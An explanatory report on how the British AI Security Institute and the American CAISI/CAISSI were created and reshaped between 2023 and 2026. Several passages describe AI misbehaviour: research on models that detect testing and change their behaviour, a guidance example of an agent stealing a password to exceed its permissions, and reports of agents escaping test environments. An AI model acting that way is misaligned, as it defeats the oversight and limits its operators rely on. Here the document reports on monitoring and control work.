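On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper setting out its policy on AI. It proposed to have existing regulators apply five general principles to AI, and to pass no new law for the time being. The paper briefly mentioned existential risk as an example of a grave but improbable danger that central government should monitor. By early November the government had a team of researchers examining frontier models and was hosting foreign leaders for two days of talks about the risks of AI.

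### The order of events in 2023

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced on 24 April 2023 with £100 million to spend. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026, instead traces the institute to a meeting at 10 Downing Street a month later, on 24 May 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and Sunak recalled that the pace was "surprising even to them".

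When the UK government created its AI taskforce in April 2023, safety was only one part of the brief. Ministers compared it to the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and they talked mostly about building British expertise in foundation models (large general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT) and putting such models to use. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) describes it as a start-up created to build the first team in a G7 country able to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, which is how ministers described it by November. Even then, the government said the taskforce's mission also included finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities.

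The taskforce turned towards safety after the Downing Street meeting. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety and that the three companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models. He also appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and already a public critic of the leading AI companies, to chair the taskforce. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report. In November its safety researchers became the institute, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took back the work of finding uses for AI and building up British capabilities.

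The government's own account is consistent with this reading. On 2 November officials wrote that the taskforce had spent "four months" building its team, so serious work would have begun around the start of July, just after Hogarth arrived.

The main evidence for how much the meeting itself contributed is Sunak's recollection three years later. Advocates outside government were also pressing Downing Street that spring, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out six days after the meeting. Because so much happened within a few weeks, nobody can say with confidence which of these changed Sunak's mind, or whether he was already convinced.

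### The Bletchley summit

Sunak promised an AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October 2023. His government launched it on 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where Alan Turing and others broke German codes during the Second World War.

On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* quotes this phrase as the institute's starting point. The declaration did not bind its signatories to any specific action. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met the heads of the main AI companies and agreed to work together on testing models before and after release.

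The summit's other lasting result was a plan for a "State of the Science" report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio would chair the writing group, countries at the summit would nominate an advisory panel, and the new institute would supply the secretariat. South Korea agreed to host the next summit.

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) consists mostly of praise for the institute. Amodei said that governments' ability to measure and monitor AI models was critical to managing the risks. Altman, Hassabis and senior figures at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also expressed support, as did several governments. Germany was more reserved, saying it was "interestedly taking notice". The companies' support is easy to overinterpret, because the institute could test their models but could not stop them from releasing anything.

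In the same press release, the government calls the institute the world's first and announces a partnership with its American counterpart, which the White House had unveiled the day before. Sunak's October speech came before both announcements. But the taskforce has the better claim to being first, because it had researchers at work before anyone had announced an institute.

Officials now described loss of control as "the most unlikely but extreme risk" that the institute would explore. This was close to the white paper's view of existential risk seven months earlier. Ministers still considered the danger improbable, but they had decided it was large enough to pay people to investigate.

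### Why a start-up without powers?

When Hogarth took over in June 2023, the department employed one full-time specialist in frontier AI. Ordinary civil service recruitment would not have fixed this quickly, because departments hire slowly and pay far less than AI companies. The government therefore built a start-up inside a ministry. Its researchers could hire and work at roughly the speed of a technology company and, as part of the state, draw on the intelligence agencies. Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer in 2024, write proudly of combining the agility of a start-up with the gravitas of the state.

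The institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star, which is high for a civil servant but low for an AI researcher. Many had turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty". The staff came from AI companies such as OpenAI and Google, from universities and from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

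This is probably the only way to find people who can do the work, but someone on a tour of duty expects to leave afterwards, possibly to return to one of the companies whose models they are testing. That gives them an obvious temptation to go easy on a past or future employer. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had done so, since the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Ilott and Leung reasonably explain that it does this because the results often contain sensitive material.

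Hogarth's own conflict of interest was easier to remove. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he said. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 reporters thought it might soon be worth $900 billion. New investors would have diluted his share, but he still gave up a large gain.

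No British law obliged companies to show their models to anyone, so the government relied on their promises for access. The pledge that Sunak had announced in June covered only the taskforce, and the government wrote that it would "seek" the same access for the institute. Ministers did not legislate because they had just published a white paper against new laws, and legislation would have taken far longer than seven months. They also argued that governments could regulate AI well only once they understood it better, so they set up the institute to gather evidence that would later inform the rules.

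The institute was called "not a regulator" for the same reason. Ministers doubted that tests could find the limits of what a model can do, or show that its safeguards would hold. If they were right, no tester could justify a government certificate of safety, so the institute's evaluations would have no pass mark.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The test requires that somebody can observe what an organisation does, and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. The British design meets much of the first condition, though the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. It meets the other two only as far as a company is willing to cooperate.

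For some time, the companies were mostly willing to cooperate. The institute had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety tests.

In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute's founders had worried about whether companies would cooperate, but had said much less about what would happen if a friendly government told the companies not to.

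Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should become less dependent on early access. They want it to help British firms that test AI systems commercially, for example by working out what a firm must be able to do before it examines models used in power stations or other critical services. A separate accreditation body could then certify the firms. They also suggest research on ways to verify developers' claims about their systems. These are sensible ideas, and the institute already has a useful asset in Inspect, its free testing software, which other governments and some AI companies use. But none of this would replace examining a dangerous model before its release.

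### Money and staff

The taskforce's initial funding in 2023 was £100 million. Ministers promised the institute the taskforce's 2024/25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. This appears to total more than the £100 million until 2030 that Araujo and colleagues recorded in their survey.

By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. The Star contrasts this with about $10 million for the American testing body. That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the American figure covers a single year and the British one is a total. Even so, the British institute was clearly larger and better funded.

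In October 2026, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. It also announced £100 million for a new laboratory that would use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic were to support that laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute tests these companies' models, so their large donations to another government project make the institute's independence a slightly more pressing question than it was in 2023.

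### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change in Munich, where politicians were gathering for a security conference. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute and the Home Office, the British interior ministry, would set up a team on criminal misuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle argued that the changes would also help economic growth, because people adopt a technology more readily when they feel protected from its abuse.

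The institute's new name is a little odd given the definitions in its founding paper. In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as preventing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from theft and attack. Testing whether a model will explain how to make anthrax is safety work under those definitions. The institute clearly continued such tests in 2025, so "security" must now have a wider meaning, close to national security.

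The institute did drop some subjects that its founders had planned to cover. They had listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy among the priorities for testing, and had proposed tools for finding bias in training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, objected that ministers were abandoning work on harms they had promised to address, without saying who would take it over. Other critics thought the new name looked like a gesture to Washington. Three days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, and the Trump administration was known to dislike talk of both "safety" and bias.

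Hogarth replied that the institute had focused on security from the start, and he was right about the emphasis. When Ilott and Leung listed the subjects of the institute's tests in November 2024, three months before the renaming, they named cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous abilities, safeguards and "impacts on society", but not bias. Still, the institute could have given bias more attention later, until Kyle closed off that possibility by excluding it by name. The renaming may have been a gesture to Washington, and its timing is suggestive, but there is little other evidence for this. Kyle's stated reasons would have made sense under any American president.

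The institute kept some of its work on society. Later in 2025 it published a study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and in 2026 manipulation was still among its main subjects. It also kept working on loss of control. By 2026 its researchers were studying whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. If they do, laboratory tests may not show whether a system will stay under control elsewhere.

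With the renaming, the institute kept catastrophic risks in its remit and dropped discrimination, as critics of the focus on existential risk had feared. This only partly supports their complaint, because ministers justified the change by pointing to criminals and hostile states, which would have been reasons to stop working on bias even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

### How the institute outlived its founders

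Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, eight months after Bletchley. No law established the institute or defined its powers, so the new Labour government under Keir Starmer could have closed it without asking Parliament. But Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and such rules require people in government who understand the models. Ilott and Leung reported by November 2024 that ministers intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, and called this "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed.

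The institute faced a second test in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. In his first week, Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and split its work among other parts of government. Ball reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) that the institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, at the centre of government. The business department took over the adoption of AI and frontier technologies, and the culture department got the government's AI incubator. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, would attend Cabinet without being a full member. Ball found it unclear how much of this work Narayan would oversee.

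The move looks like a promotion for the institute, because its current directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, now write to the prime minister directly. De Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023. On 29 November 2026, their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned about companies that use AI to build their next models. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors say they remain "highly uncertain" but believe that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

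Burnham also credited Sunak with establishing the institute, which he called "a global asset". A Labour prime minister has little to gain from praising a Conservative one, so this is fairly good evidence that the institute has support in both main parties. Burnham also seems to have acted on the letter. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

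### What became of the frontier AI bill?

Labour has not passed the law it promised. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the government committed to seeking suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models. In November Kyle said that a bill in 2025 would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the institute independent of ministers. The government postponed the bill during 2025. Newspapers reported that ministers did not want to diverge from the Trump administration, and later that they hoped to settle a dispute over AI and copyright in the same bill.

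Ministers gave mixed signals in the autumn of 2026. On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. Four days later Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The law under discussion that day was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies. Ministers said they would explore whether that bill and related rules could cover loss of control, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. This could be useful, but a bill of this kind mainly protects the organisations that an AI system might attack and does not tell the system's developer what to do before release.

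The fullest case for a frontier AI law is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It calls the institute's work invaluable but lists ten gaps in the British framework. For instance, nobody has a legal right of access to models, developers need not report incidents, and the government has no power to restrict or halt a release. The report also recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers could not easily dismiss the report as the work of the opposition.

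On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposed both a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI and a legal duty to submit models for independent testing, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find it had, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Officials reportedly also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

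The argument has some force. The leading Western developers are mostly American, and if Britain alone imposes a burden on them, they can launch their newest models elsewhere. Liam Byrne, the Labour politician who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI that companies sell in Britain. The two men disagree about bargaining power. OpenAI and Anthropic already let the institute run similar tests voluntarily, so perhaps they would not give up British customers just to avoid a compulsory one. They might if they expected other countries to follow with tests of their own, or if Washington objected.

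Britain lost early access for 17 days in September without having passed any law, so goodwill is a poorer protection than Reynolds suggests. But the White House caused the interruption, and British law does not bind the White House. At most, a statute could have kept the models off the British market until the institute had seen them. That threat works only on a company that fears losing the British market more than it fears annoying the American government.

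Reynolds's objection applies to duties on developers, but not to a statutory footing for the institute itself, which was the other half of the 2024 plan. An act that only established the institute, protected its independence and required it to report to Parliament would impose no duties on any American company. It would also make the institute harder to abolish than the department that housed it until July 2026.

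## How was the American testing body created, and why has it been remade?

The American testing body has had three names since 2023, and Congress has never passed a law to establish it. Under President Joe Biden it was the US AI Safety Institute. President Donald Trump's administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 into the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff have tested models under all three names, but successive officials have changed which risks the staff study, how much they may publish and who supervises them.

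### A safety institute inside a standards agency

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and his administration announced the institute two days later, while other governments were meeting at Bletchley Park. The order gave the Department of Commerce tasks such as writing guidelines for testing, and the department created the institute to carry them out. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* loosely credits the order itself with establishing the institute. Because the institute did not legally depend on the order, it survived when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

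The department placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and helps keep the country's official time. NIST also writes standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice. It had a reputation for neutrality and some relevant experience, having already published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, but it had no power to make AI companies do anything.

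Some NIST employees thought the new institute would damage that reputation. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop a standard method of training language models on human feedback, and he had then founded a non-profit that studied how to keep AI under control. He had said publicly that he saw a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people. VentureBeat's anonymous sources said staff feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity.

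Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, appointed Christiano head of AI safety the following month anyway. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how widespread the protest was. The worry was reasonable for a measurement agency, because a test result is less persuasive if people think the tester already knows what he wants to find. But few people without strong views about the dangers of AI had spent years working out how to test for them, and Christiano was among the best qualified candidates.

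Elizabeth Kelly directed the institute, and Elham Tabassi was its chief technology officer. The institute also had a consortium of outside organisations to consult, with more than 280 members by December 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

In August 2024 the institute reached its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record what both sides intend but which courts do not usually enforce. Either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking a law. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint evaluations of one model from each company.

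### An institute without a law

An institute of this kind is quick to set up because it doesn't need Congress's approval. Raimondo's department went from announcing the institute to having a team of testers at work in less than a year. The next commerce secretary had the same freedom and could rename the institute, replace its director or give it new priorities without a vote.

The institute's budget was also small, at $10 million for its first full year. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI still receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what UK AISI gets, which would make the British budget about $80 million. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads (an invented but plausible figure), $10 million is enough for 40 people. Many more frontier developers are based in the United States than in Britain, so the American institute arguably needs more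 money than the British one.

Britain's institute also has no law establishing it, yet it kept its main tasks and grew under three prime ministers, so the lack of a law cannot fully explain the American changes. British ministers of both parties wanted roughly the same institute, whereas Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order and his officials regarded "safety" as a pretext for regulation. Without a law, the American institute had nothing to protect it from that disagreement.

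### What changed in June 2025

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would stay inside NIST, which described it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025).

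By comparison, the Biden-era institute had three aims, which Longterm Wiki lists as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading safety practices and supporting coordination among people working on safety. The new task list did not contain the word "safety". It survives almost unchanged on the body's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI". The main tasks are:

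- **Standards.** Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
- **Tests of commercial models.** Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security.
- **Tests of rivals' models.** Assess what foreign systems can do, how widely people use them, and whether they contain backdoors or other hidden malicious behaviour.
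- **Diplomacy.** Represent American interests abroad, in particular against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

Arguing against excessive foreign regulation of American models is a strange job for a testing body. A foreign regulator who wants to know whether an American model is dangerous might well ask CAISI. Its staff could do both jobs honestly, but the regulator would have some reason to discount their reassurances.

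The body must focus its tests of commercial models on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Government testing already covered all three, so much of the institute's work could continue. Research on loss of control fits the phrase less well, because an investigator can show that a model writes working attack software but can at most collect hints that a future model might escape its operators. Someone who took the wording literally would study that danger only after it had become visible.

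Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies for AI safeguards, nevertheless received the change fairly warmly. Its president, Brad Carson, thought the attention to vulnerabilities and model evaluation showed that the administration understood the need for both innovation and security. He wanted lawmakers to give CAISI enough resources and authority. His response was probably in part a tactful way of defending an institute that the administration could have closed.

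CAISI continued to test models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found to have shortcomings and security risks. Its staff also worked on less political questions. The publications that NIST lists include a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models and a review of ways to monitor AI systems after release. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI systems before agencies use them.

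CAISI did nonetheless emphasize competition. When its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced it to NIST's advisory committee in March 2026, he listed five areas of work: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Some useful research on extinction risk could have fit under "secure deployment", but the list did not include catastrophic risk, even though the institute began as a response to it.

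### Two directors and three new agreements

Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the job for four days. Axios wrote that the administration had reportedly pushed him out, and ABC News later stated as fact that it had fired him. One possible explanation is Anthropic's bad relations with parts of the government. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published in June, notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had openly disdained the company. But the Commerce Department was still willing to work with Anthropic and had recently renegotiated its testing agreement with the company, so a connection to Anthropic was not disqualifying in itself.

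The next director was Chris Fall, who was an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He had just spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a research non-profit, according to MeriTalk.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI would evaluate their models before and after release and do related research. The department had also rewritten the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI now had agreements with five leading developers, more than its predecessor ever had. Axios called the administration's new interest in oversight "a sharp change" from its earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails.

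The agreements gave CAISI more work but no more power, and they did not settle which part of the government would be in charge of testing. News of a possible executive order on advanced AI had appeared the day before, and several agencies more powerful than CAISI wanted a part in it.

### The order of 2 June

Trump was expected to sign that order on 21 May but abandoned it, then signed another on 2 June (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). O'Brien's headline exaggerates the difference between the two. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

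*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes to the order. The government would get early access to a model for up to 30 days rather than 90, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult. Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days. The title of Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) therefore describes the change fairly, although most of the order stayed the same.

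*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about defending computers. It required agencies to strengthen their own networks, help hospitals, banks and utilities get better security tools, and set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. Section 3, which covers frontier models, required two things within 60 days, by 1 August.

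The first was a classified set of tests for measuring how good a model is at hacking. Officials would use it to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The second was a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose other trusted partners for early access. Those partners would use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

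The order divides responsibility as follows.

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the benchmark and design the voluntary framework | The Treasury; the War Department, through the National Security Agency (NSA); Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency (CISA) | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the commerce secretary, through NIST's director |
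| Set the threshold for a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others from the War Department |

The order never mentions CAISI. The director of CAISI's parent agency must be consulted about the tests and the framework, but has no guaranteed part in setting the threshold. Officials could still involve CAISI under a general instruction to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", and the order did not cancel CAISI's agreements with the five developers. But the government put other agencies in charge of an important new system for testing frontier models.

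It makes sense to give the NSA a large role in testing hacking ability, because it employs expert hackers and knows about weaknesses that it cannot discuss with a civilian agency. However, the benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a dangerous biological virus would fall below the threshold, so the framework for early access would not apply to it. CAISI could still examine the model under its own agreements, if the developer allowed that.

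The access period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not to the public, though people often describe it as 30 days before release. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, officials could first see it on 2 August, 60 days before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would also be within the limit. The order has no rule for counting the days if a company skips the trusted partners and releases a model straight to the public.

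Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits. This stops officials from using the section as a legal basis for compulsory licences but leaves any other powers they have intact, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing, though it is sometimes called one. Later in June, Lutnick used one of those other powers, export controls, against Anthropic, and Axios judged that this effectively created a licensing regime.

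### Why did CAISI stop publishing?

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew. The White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results for frontier models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In the letter published by his office (2026), he argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI had become a trusted partner of the leading laboratories. He also appealed to the administration's own priorities, pointing out that CAISI's public reports had compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about DeepSeek's security flaws. Companies could not avoid an unsafe Chinese product, he argued, if the warning was not published. Budd supported a strong role for the NSA and asked only that CAISI be allowed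 to publish "to the extent possible".

Budd took the order to mean that the NSA's director could decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The sentence is ambiguous, but it more naturally means that the director decides the threshold. Either way, it concerns the new classified benchmark. The order did not require CAISI to stop publishing its own unclassified evaluations, so the halt was a separate decision.

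Officials had some reason to withhold the results. A report that shows which safeguards failed can help an attacker, and criminals can use a report on a model's hacking ability to choose a model. UK AISI keeps some of its results private for similar reasons. But officials could have withheld the dangerous details and still published a summary. Without a summary, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found a problem, whether the company fixed it, or whether the test was any good.

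ABC News overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. After the reported halt, CAISI completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and NIST lists the assessment among its publications. The list also includes joint work with UK AISI and an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

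The White House may have exempted Chinese models or relaxed the halt after Budd's complaint. Most of the models named in CAISI's public assessments since June 2025 were Chinese. That is to be expected of a body instructed to study foreign rivals, but it means the public has learned more from American government testers about DeepSeek than about the models most Americans use. Members of Congress were still asking in August why the safety reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

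### Who runs it now?

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been intended to be temporary. That may be true, but it fits poorly with the department's announcement in April, which described him as having the scientific leadership to make America the world leader in evaluating frontier models. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

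Raman also has less authority than his title suggests. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Budd had addressed his June letter to these two men and only copied Lutnick, so at least one well-informed senator already thought the White House was making the decisions.

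The administration now planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Coordination had been poor across the government. In June, Axios had described a quarrel between Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, over the response to advanced AI. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

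ABC News described a looser arrangement in November. Two anonymous former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees would alter or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Supporters hoped that being close to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

UK AISI gained influence when it moved to the centre of government in July 2026, but by then it had a large budget and two named directors, and was publishing regularly. CAISI has an acting head with another full-time job, and its staff have already had to stop publishing many of their results. If the White House asked them to soften a finding about an American model, the public would probably never hear of it.

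### How was the June order carried out?

The deadline for the benchmark and the framework passed on 1 August. There is little public evidence of what happened next, partly because the benchmark is secret. In October Reuters described CAISSI as playing a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, which suggests that a framework existed and that the NSA had not taken over everything.

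In September, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI for 17 days while American agencies finished their own reviews, so those agencies were examining models before release. Nobody has shown that the reviews took place under the June framework. But the companies' compliance shows that a "voluntary" request from the White House can be difficult to refuse, whatever the order says about licences.

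A joint publication in October is the clearest sign that CAISSI and the security agencies are working together. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives companies ten voluntary practices for handling accidents while they train or test AI agents, systems that can act on their own. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight.

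For example, suppose an engineer tells an agent to speed up a program. The agent finds it lacks permission to change a file, so it steals a colleague's password and changes the file anyway. This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to steal the password. If a hacker had planted a hidden message telling it to do so, it would be an ordinary attack.

The ten practices cover five stages:

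1. **Prepare** technical controls, and train staff to respond.
2. **Detect** unexpected activity, and make sure that the monitors themselves are secure.
3. **Respond** by keeping evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity.
4. **Recover** by checking and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work.
5. **Report** to those affected, to the government and to the public.

This guidance is about loss of control, though it isn't labelled that way. Sixteen months after the administration removed "safety" from the institute's title, its staff were advising companies on how to stop agents that ignored their operators. In the meantime, AI agents had demonstrated the risk by getting out of test environments that autumn. The advice is voluntary, including the practice of notifying the government, so officials may still hear of an incident only if the company chooses to tell them.

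### "Super Intelligence" and the name CAISSI

Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026, the day he met AI companies to unveil their safety accord. The order directed every executive department and agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents. It does not change the wording of laws, because a president cannot rewrite a statute. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition, which gives SI the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a particular section of federal law. That section covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting its surroundings, which can include a film recommendation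 system.

The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Giella explained the term a week after the 28 November deadline, the definition was still the one borrowed from existing law.

In the AI industry, "superintelligence" means an intellect far beyond the best human minds, which does not yet exist. Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for Congress to ban superintelligence, and a federal official who read the word in the government's sense would think the ban covered spam filters.

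NIST adopted the new term on its main AI page the day after Trump signed the order. The page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), though it still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". Other agencies have been less consistent. Giella found that the Energy Department had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that Congress would also keep it, except when referring to a model that had come close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

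The order explains the change from CAISI to CAISSI, which did not change the institute's mission as much as the 2025 conversion had. That conversion dropped "safety" from the institute's purpose and gave it a commercial and diplomatic role. The most important changes of 2026 came months before the new name, when the White House created a testing system centered on the NSA and restricted what CAISI could publish.

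CAISSI is still doing technical work. On 24 November it released a draft on measuring uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. Researchers might give 100 novices a difficult laboratory task with only the internet to help, and give another 100 the same task with an AI model as well. If 10 in the first group succeed and 25 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Studies like this are the best available way to find out whether a model would help a terrorist, and a shared method would make different companies' results comparable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's list of publications.

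## What can temporary task forces and advisory panels do?

A temporary task force can bring together agencies that disagree over how to respond to a risk, such as the Treasury and the Pentagon, and recommend a policy, usually by a deadline. The staff of a testing body can establish that a model is good at hacking, but they cannot settle such a dispute. A scientific panel summarizes what researchers know and leaves the policy to others. Task forces and panels have no staff who test models and cannot give companies orders.

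| Body | Members | Task | Deadline | Output | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Agency heads, cabinet members and David Sacks | Assess AI's risks and opportunities, and say what the government should do | 120 days, to February 2027 | Demands for incident reports; dates for company audits | At work in December 2026 |
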